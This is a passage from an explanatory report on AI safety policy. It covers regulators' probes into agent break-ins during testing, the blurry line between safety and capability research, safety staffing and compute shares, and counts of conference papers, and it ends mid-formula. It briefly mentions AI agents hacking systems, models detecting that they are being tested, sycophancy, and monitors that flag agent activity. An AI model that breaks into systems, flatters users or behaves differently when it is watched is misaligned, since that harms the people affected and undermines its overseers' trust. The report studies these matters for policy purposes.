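Regulators are also using older powers. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. Such inquiries can uncover what a company left out of its own account. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic had said its break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back.

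The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. The break-ins happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's strongest powers would not cover the period when a new model is least understood and often has its safeguards switched off.

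Another lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A company that delays a model on its own runs less legal risk but bears the whole commercial cost.

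## Can safety work be separated from capability research?

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period covers only capability research, so someone at the company has to decide which experiments improve capabilities and which only make models safer. Any plan to slow capability research while safety work continues requires the same decision, and some of the field's most influential work is hard to classify as one or the other.

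### Learning from human feedback

The best-known hard case is training AI systems on human preferences, a method that began in safety research and helped make chatbots commercially useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to give AI systems goals too complex to write down as a formula. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. Their work addressed two problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrongly specified goals and scalable oversight. Amodei co-wrote both papers.

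In the 2017 method, a person watches two clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices. If clips A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, there is a 73% chance that the person picks A. The system then practises on its own, using the reward model's scores as its reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that, to save human effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time could teach it a complex new behaviour.

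OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and often didn't do what people asked. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a child, it might reply with a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had people compare the model's answers, then trained it on their preferences to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

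InstructGPT was progress on aligning language models, as OpenAI's researchers described it. It was also capability research, because a company selling a chatbot could now satisfy customers better with a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can also make models sycophantic.

Reinforcement learning, a single stage of training, is still used for both capability and safety. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a company combines the two kinds of training in one run, there is no natural way to divide the computing cost between safety and capability.

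### A test that uses benchmark scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about what counts as safety work with a measurement. Researchers treat some benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, as measures of safety. But if more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark anyway, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

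The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

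Here is a small example with five invented models and invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | −2 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 50 | −1 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 30 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 1.5 | 70 | 50 |

With only two capability tests, the method weights them equally. Model D is average at maths and 1.41 standard deviations above average in knowledge, so its capability score is (0 + 1.41) / √2 = 1. The agreement between two rankings of *n* models is Spearman's correlation,

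$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 18, and ρ is only 10%. A company could probably raise its truthfulness score here by training a more capable model, but it would need to do something else to resist jailbreaks.

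In the real data, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
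| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
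| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, the benchmark most relevant to human feedback, looks much like an ordinary capability test. In other areas, benchmarks from the same research field often gave different results. In machine ethics, ETHICS scores rose with capability but MACHIAVELLI scores didn't, because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right and MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Scores on older robustness tests that use tricky wording also correlated with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests didn't.

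Even two measures of the same property can differ in how much they depend on accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right half the time with 50% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time with 80% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated, but it has a worse score on a common measure, the Brier score (0.25 against 0.10, where lower is better), because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

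Companies do use the wrong benchmarks to measure safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another set in which the passage contains the answer. The second set is included for comparison. It mostly tests reading, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless presented results on this set as a measure of safety.

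### What a high correlation leaves open

Progress on a safety problem is still valuable when it correlates highly with capability. If a chatbot stops repeating a dangerous medical myth, its users are better off whether the cause was a new safety technique or a larger model. Ren and colleagues are concerned with where to spend effort. If a problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on one that persists or gets worse, such as sycophancy or help with weapons.

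The correlation can also mislead readers about why capable models score well on safety benchmarks. Companies with the most computing power may also employ the most safety researchers, so their models' high safety scores could come from real safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge, so it measures capability about as closely as TruthfulQA does. It is hard to use for safetywashing only because the researchers reversed its scores, which makes more capable models look worse.

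The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The measured correlation for the popular Chatbot Arena ranking is 62%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 80%. The models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are also much weaker than today's, and Ren and colleagues say developers should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

A better way to judge a particular safety technique is to apply it to one model and compare the model's results before and after, including on capability benchmarks. Anthropic's classifier tests came close to this. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would stick to such a norm, because those who studied robustness to blurred and damaged images once used measures that controlled for general ability, and later papers gradually stopped using them. But an auditor, unlike a benchmark's designer, could insist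 on a before-and-after comparison.

The method also left out subjects without established benchmarks, including most work on understanding a model's internal activity. And because it sorts benchmarks, it can't sort the thousands of jobs that run on a company's computers, as a limit on capability research would require.

### A definition for limiting compute

Such limits became a serious proposal in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In November, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify the figures, and move much of that power from capability research to customers and safety. Larsen and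 Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates its compute.

A company under a cap could gain a lot by relabelling its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to withstand this. They say that cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies change or redescribe their work to escape the definition. They also say the rules should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

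Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Their definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proved too hard to judge which activities qualify, they would consider dropping one or both exemptions.

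They would rather count some safety work as capability research by mistake than miss capability research disguised as something else. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and may use up to 15 for capability research. If an auditor wrongly counts 5 units of safety work toward that limit, only 10 remain for capability research, and progress is slower than intended. If the auditor instead misses 20 units of disguised capability research, the company can use 35, more than twice the limit. Activities that use very little compute hardly matter either way, so the definition would barely restrict theoretical work done on a laptop.

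This preference makes sense for a cap, but it means that safety work falling under the cap has to compete with capability research for the same 15 units, and a company worried about its competitors would probably cut the safety work first. Larsen and Dean's version of the rule is especially broad. It counts any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety, and it lists data filtering among its central examples. Taken literally, that could include removing text about biological hazards before training, one of the more promising safety measures for models that anyone can download.

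A narrow rule has worse problems. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute used to develop a model, because a narrow definition would let developers leave out activities that are integral to the process. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says limits on resources such as compute look fairly easy to game. To make gaming harder, Larsen and Dean suggest in the full version on their website that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they have classed as non-capability work. An auditor would choose the projects at random, weighted towards larger ones, so a company couldn't hide a huge training run behind dozens of small safety studies.

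### Three kinds of work that are hard to classify

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. When Anthropic's researchers used an interpretability tool to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had detected that it was being tested, they were doing narrow safety work. But a tool that can show why a model flatters its users may also show why it fails at algebra, which could help engineers train a stronger model.

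The overlap is likely to grow as the field becomes more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving problems directly. An auditor applying Westover and Sheffield's principles could reasonably exempt interpretability work that only inspects or monitors a finished model. If the results help decide how the next model is trained, it is safer to count the work as capability research.

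Evaluations are easier to separate from capability research. Asking a finished model a thousand questions about chemical weapons doesn't make it more capable. The same questions become capability research if engineers train on the answers or use the scores to choose between training methods, and a hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log whether the text from a model's internal use feeds into training. Those logs would settle many cases without anyone having to guess what the staff intended, but they wouldn't show whether an engineer had looked at the scores and chosen a training method based on them.

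Automated safety research is the hardest kind of safety work to separate from capability research. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is quickly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, and that the remaining bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months. If so, AI agents will mostly write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Capability research needs the same skills, so a company that trains an agent to do safety research better also makes it better at capability research.

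The definition should still allow a company to use an existing agent on a narrow safety project. But thousands of agents running experiments use too much compute for an auditor to ignore. The auditor can't tell from a job's title what the agents are doing, so somebody would have to read a sample of the experiments.

### Does safety work speed up capability research?

The case for accepting the overlap is that most useful safety work also makes products better. A company can sell an email agent to many more customers if the agent resists prompt injection. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost less to run than its old ones and refuse fewer harmless requests, which helps both safety and sales. Companies readily adopt measures like these, but they would adopt one that made the product worse only if a law required it or an unusually principled chief executive insisted on it.

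In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. By that definition, good safety work makes further capability research less dangerous, and a company may well respond by doing more of that research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists the ability to restrain capability development as a separate requirement.

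*Defining alignment research* adds that research is hard to classify by its effects because important discoveries tend to apply across fields. Early physicists who studied the stars discovered laws that also govern objects on Earth. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably be just as hard to confine to safety.

On the other hand, a loose label lets companies count product work as safety. Ren and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Companies want to look responsible, researchers apply for grants that favour safety, and people may treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. A firm that counted every improvement in following instructions as safety work could report a large safety programme even if it worked only on problems its customers would have paid it to solve.

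TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue over whether a project is alignment or capabilities work are often really asking whether someone is a good person for working on it. That may partly explain why the debate gets heated, but a project's effect on capabilities would matter even if everyone involved had good motives.

*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) argues that safety researchers are mistaken when they reassure themselves that capability researchers already know anything a safety researcher might come up with. One reason is that complex questions have so many parts and possible lines of attack. The 2017 work on human preferences fits this argument, since people with a safety aim developed a method that capability researchers then found very useful. It doesn't show how much sooner chatbots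 became useful as a result, because somebody else might have found a similar method within a year or two.

Safety knowledge can also stay secret because it overlaps with capability research. Tan (2026) speculates that AI companies have alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, one company may know how to fix a fault that is still present in the models its competitors release.

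Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a regulator that fixes the shares of compute for safety, capabilities and customers before knowing how well safety research will work. Fixing the shares early does little harm if safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the regulator's choices become more sensitive to what safety research turns out to do, because the same share of compute can have quite different effects. The results depend on assumptions about the risk of catastrophe, but they are a good reason to measure how much safety work advances capabilities before writing fixed shares into law.

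For now, whether to classify work as safety or capability research depends on the purpose of the classification. A funder deciding whether to support something like the 2017 research could fairly call it safety work and judge it on its merits. An auditor enforcing a cap on capability research should count the training behind InstructGPT toward the cap, because exempting it would let a company improve its main product without limit.

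## What do AI companies spend on safety, and how secure are its teams?

Any figure for safety spending depends on which people and computers count as part of safety work. Researchers and journalists have counted staff, publications and compute, and they get very different answers for the same companies.

### Counting staff

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together.

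Olson calls this a rough estimate, and Mentat objects that it doesn't define safety work. The estimate also leaves out people who do safety work part of the time, such as an engineer who trains a model both to write better code and to refuse to write viruses. If 1,000 of the other employees spent a fifth of their time on safety, that would add the equivalent of 200 full-time employees and raise the share to 5.2%.

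A September 2025 tally meant to cover the whole field, including universities, charities and government institutes, found about 600 full-time posts in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical posts had grown by about 21% a year. The compiler found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

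This tally lists 15 technical safety positions and 10 governance positions at OpenAI, while Olson's figure from six months later is about 200. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of who counts as safety staff. The tally also lists one charity, Apart Research, twice, once with 10 positions and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 positions, put the real number at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of very powerful AI.

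The main objection to the tally, as to Olson's count, is that it leaves people out. It covers people at organisations known for safety, so it misses a university researcher who splits the week between ordinary language models and making them harder to attack. It also misses many Chinese groups. Still, the field is clearly small. Even if the true total were three times the tally's 1,100, it would be 3,300, less than a third of the workforce of Olson's four companies.

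### Counting publications

Another analysis collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all from 2025 or earlier, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic.

The fall at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company was doing less safety research. Anthropic publishes much of that research on a separate alignment website, which the analysis left out, and a reader listed more than a dozen posts that appear only there. Anthropic also had more products to announce by 2025 than in 2021. DeepMind publishes a lot of work on applying AI to science, which makes its safety share look small but has little to do with how it divides its effort on language models.

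Companies are also more willing to publish safety research than capability research, which competitors could copy. Suppose a company finishes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year, then publishes nine of the capability projects and eight of the safety projects. Safety would be 10% of its projects but 47% of its publications. An outsider who sees only the publications couldn't calculate safety's share of the projects.

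### Anthropic's week of compute

Compute is easier to measure than effort. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for one week, July 13–20. Safety research took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only research and development done by AI.

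Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate because the figure excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team might spend months studying one finished model on a small number of chips, so safety can take up a larger share of people's time than of compute.

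The figure could also be wrong in the other direction, because Anthropic chose the week and did the classification itself. A week is also short enough for one big training run to change the result. IT之家 reports that Anthropic treats the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

Some safety work depends more on people's time than on compute. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Doubling the compute for monitoring wouldn't change how many records people read unless Anthropic also gave reviewers more time.

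### One company, four percentages

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, give an invented example of how a company might report its compute. They also show how the same company might look after moving most of its capability compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
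| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

"Other research" means research that does little or nothing for capabilities. If all of it is safety research, then before the change safety gets 4% of the company's compute, which is about 6% of its research compute (4 / 68). If the safeguard classifiers also count as safety, the share rises to 8% of all compute, or about 11% (8 / 72) when compute for customers and idle machines is excluded.

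A company could truthfully publish any of these numbers. Anthropic's figure is closest to the second in what it measures, since it covers research compute and leaves out classifiers. At 6%, it is also about the same size, but the example is made up, so the match doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure.

In the "after" column, safety research has grown from 4% to 11% of all compute, slightly less than a threefold increase. Its share of research compute has grown from 6% to 37%, mostly because capability research has shrunk. The balance between the two has improved, but a reader who saw only the rise to 37% could also be misled into thinking that safety researchers had six times as many chips as before. Companies should therefore publish the amount of compute as well as the share.

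### How an audited disclosure would work

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish an audited breakdown like this regularly, perhaps every two weeks.

The company would first log every job on its computers, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would include the code and data. When a model answers questions, the log would normally include the transcript, unless the company has promised a customer not to keep one. If an internal agent launched a research job, the log would link the two, so that the company couldn't disguise a training experiment as routine chatbot use.

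Next, the company would convert its different chips to a common unit, because newer ones are faster. Suppose safety research runs on 400 old chips and capability research on 300 new ones that are each three times as fast. Safety research would then have 57% of the chips but only 31% of the computing power (400 / 1,300). The company would have to publish its conversion rates so that outsiders could check whether it had chosen them to make safety's share look larger.

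AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use. The published report would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and give an estimate of the error.

Dean and Larsen want a false report to carry a penalty. They would start by putting the figures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or a new regulation with stronger penalties. They expect the risk of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully. Some of the cheating that worries them most doesn't require an outright lie. A company could run experiments on someone else's computers, or stretch the definition of non-capability work a little further with each report.

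They concede that a determined company could get around the basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research from one that uses 19%. But the error would be larger than the 4% that the example company uses for other research. The disclosures would therefore be much better for enforcing a limit on capability research than for proving that a company does a decent amount of safety work.

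They would still have been useful for checking the best-known promise in this area.

### The 20% pledge and the call for a third

In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI. A year later, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both as forerunners of the 2026 proposals.

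| Figure | Share | What counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's count, 2026 | 3.4% | Full-time safety staff | All staff at four companies |
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | 6% | Safety research | Research and development compute |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Alignment of superintelligence | Compute secured by 2023 |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets |

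Safety spending falls well short of the targets, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A research budget pays for salaries as well as compute. If a company spent half its budget on each, and safety had 6% of the compute and 15% of the salaries, safety's share of the budget would be 10.5%. The company would still have to roughly triple that share to reach a third.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to alignment was less generous than it sounds because it referred to a fixed stock. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years. The 20 units pledged to alignment would then be 1.25% of the total. A pledge of 20% of each year's total would have meant 320 units in that fourth year.

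According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never gave its alignment team the promised resources, not even the smaller amount. Outsiders couldn't see this at the time. If OpenAI had published audited figures every two weeks, the shortfall would probably have been public within a few months.

### Who should give up the compute?

If an AI company spends more compute on safety, it has less for other work, at least until it gets more chips. Gan modelled whether a regulator should take that compute from serving customers or from capability research.

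The model covers one company from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. With no intervention, this period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of compute, customers 45% and safety 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. The regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. It may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount, or delay any stage of progress by more than a year.

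Gan adds up the danger at every moment to get a total hazard *H*. The chance of catastrophe is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Without intervention *P* is 75%, so *H* is about 1.39. Halving *H* brings *P* down to 50%. Safety research lowers the hazard by building up knowledge, and the speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute, *s*:

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

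The speed of learning, *y*, is 1 when safety gets its starting 5% share of compute. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns some things by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so tripling safety's share to 15% makes learning only about 37% faster.

If the compute comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the original schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. But the company also runs each of those models for longer, which adds some risk, and customers wait longer for better ones. Halving the research share postpones the end by only 4.1 months, because in the mathematical model progress depends on the square root of research compute, and compute keeps growing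 while the company waits.

The choice then depends on how many research chips can switch to serving customers at the end of the period. If all of them can, customers gain a lot when the research finishes, so slowing it down would hurt them, and the compute for safety work should come from the customers' share. If none can, delay hurts customers much less, and some of the compute should come from capability research as well. The break-even point is where customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the research ends.

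Suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have had during the 18 months. Taking all the extra safety compute from customers, and spending more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Early spending helps because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month. Among the rules Gan tested, adding cuts to capability research improved the result by less than one percentage point.

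These results favour taking the compute from customers, but they depend on how much compute capability research already uses. Above about 64%, capability research becomes the cheaper source, even if every chip can switch to customers afterwards. Gan notes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. That may be right, but the 73% also includes safety research and anything else that doesn't serve paying customers. In Dean and Larsen's example company, capability research uses 64% of compute, almost exactly the threshold.

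The more people can learn about safety without dedicated compute, the more a delay in capability research achieves by itself and the less extra chips add. Anthropic's observation that safety research needs relatively little compute therefore supports slowing capability research, although Anthropic didn't offer it as an argument for that.

The probabilities are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the starting shares. The model has one company and a regulator that can see and enforce how the company uses its compute. Rivals are represented only by the limit on delay. The main version also assumes that the danger ends when AI passes the top experts, which many safety researchers would find very hard to believe. Gan reports that letting some danger continue barely changes who should pay. It would matter more to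 anyone who took the 51% literally.

The model is most useful for showing which facts a regulator needs. The most important are how much compute goes to capability research, which audited disclosures would show, and whether the chips used for it could serve customers instead.

### The teams that OpenAI dissolved

A share of compute is of little use if the team meant to use it is disbanded. OpenAI's 20% pledge went with a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Fortune reports that both leaders resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed.

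In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) had left the company (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved another group, its Mission Alignment team.

Closing a team doesn't always end its work, because a company can move the staff to product teams, where they may have more influence on what gets released. Olson's count of about 200 safety staff suggests that OpenAI still had many people doing this work in March 2026. But the closures do weaken the 20% compute pledge. A separate team can complain when it doesn't get the compute it was allocated. If its members are spread across the company, each has to argue with a manager who also has a product to ship, and nobody outside can tell whether the 20% is still set aside.

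Headcount also doesn't measure experience. If 50 new graduates replace 50 senior researchers, the total stays the same, but the company loses people who knew why earlier safeguards had failed and had the standing to object to a release.

### The October dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides agree on very little about why, and Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

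OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its work requires a high degree of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It didn't publicly specify the information.

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter that the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI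 fired them for placing safety above its near-term interests.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Deciding between them would require knowing what the three shared, whether OpenAI's policy allowed it and how the company had treated similar cases. OpenAI may have good reason to keep some of these details private, but it could let an independent investigator read the messages and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information.

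The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI was right about the policy. METR relies on employees to explain what happened and point out which records matter. An employee who has seen three colleagues dismissed, at least one of them apparently over contact with METR, will probably check with a lawyer before answering a question, or give a shorter answer. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

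OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator and naming someone outside the chain of command who can settle doubtful cases quickly. A written rule would protect the company's secrets better than one employees have to guess at. It would also make it harder for a company to punish someone for being frank and claim the reason was confidentiality.

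## How much published research is about safety?

Published papers are easier to count than a company's staff or compute, because anyone can read them. In 2026 two groups counted them at the leading AI conferences, and both found that safety's share of accepted papers had risen from less than 1% to more than 6% in about five years. Other counts put safety at 2–4% of research, mostly because they define safety, or AI research as a whole, differently.

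### Two counts of conference papers

One count covered the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four categories: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety category, which was for work on frontier models and misalignment.

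Silva covered 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences, four others on AI and language, and three devoted to ethics. Silva used the narrow definition of safety and counted work on aligning, securing or interpreting highly capable models. A DeepSeek model again screened the titles and abstracts and flagged 3,172 possible safety papers. A later version of the model rechecked those and removed any in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

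| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share | Safety papers at ten venues (Silva) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so adding it probably won't change the result much.

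Some of the rise comes from researchers changing which systems they attack. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research, while a paper on fooling a chatbot counts as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore be counted as moving into safety, despite staying in the same field. This classification is defensible, since a chatbot can do more kinds of harm, but it makes safety research look scarcer in 2020 than it was.

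### How far to trust the labels

The three-conference count used a model to label papers, and its instructions were adjusted until the results seemed fair. The model's reasoning for every paper is published, so anyone can look up a label and dispute it, but the count gives no error rate.

Silva did more checking. A model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeated the work on samples of several hundred papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the count. Even 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because two models that both keep most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

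$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

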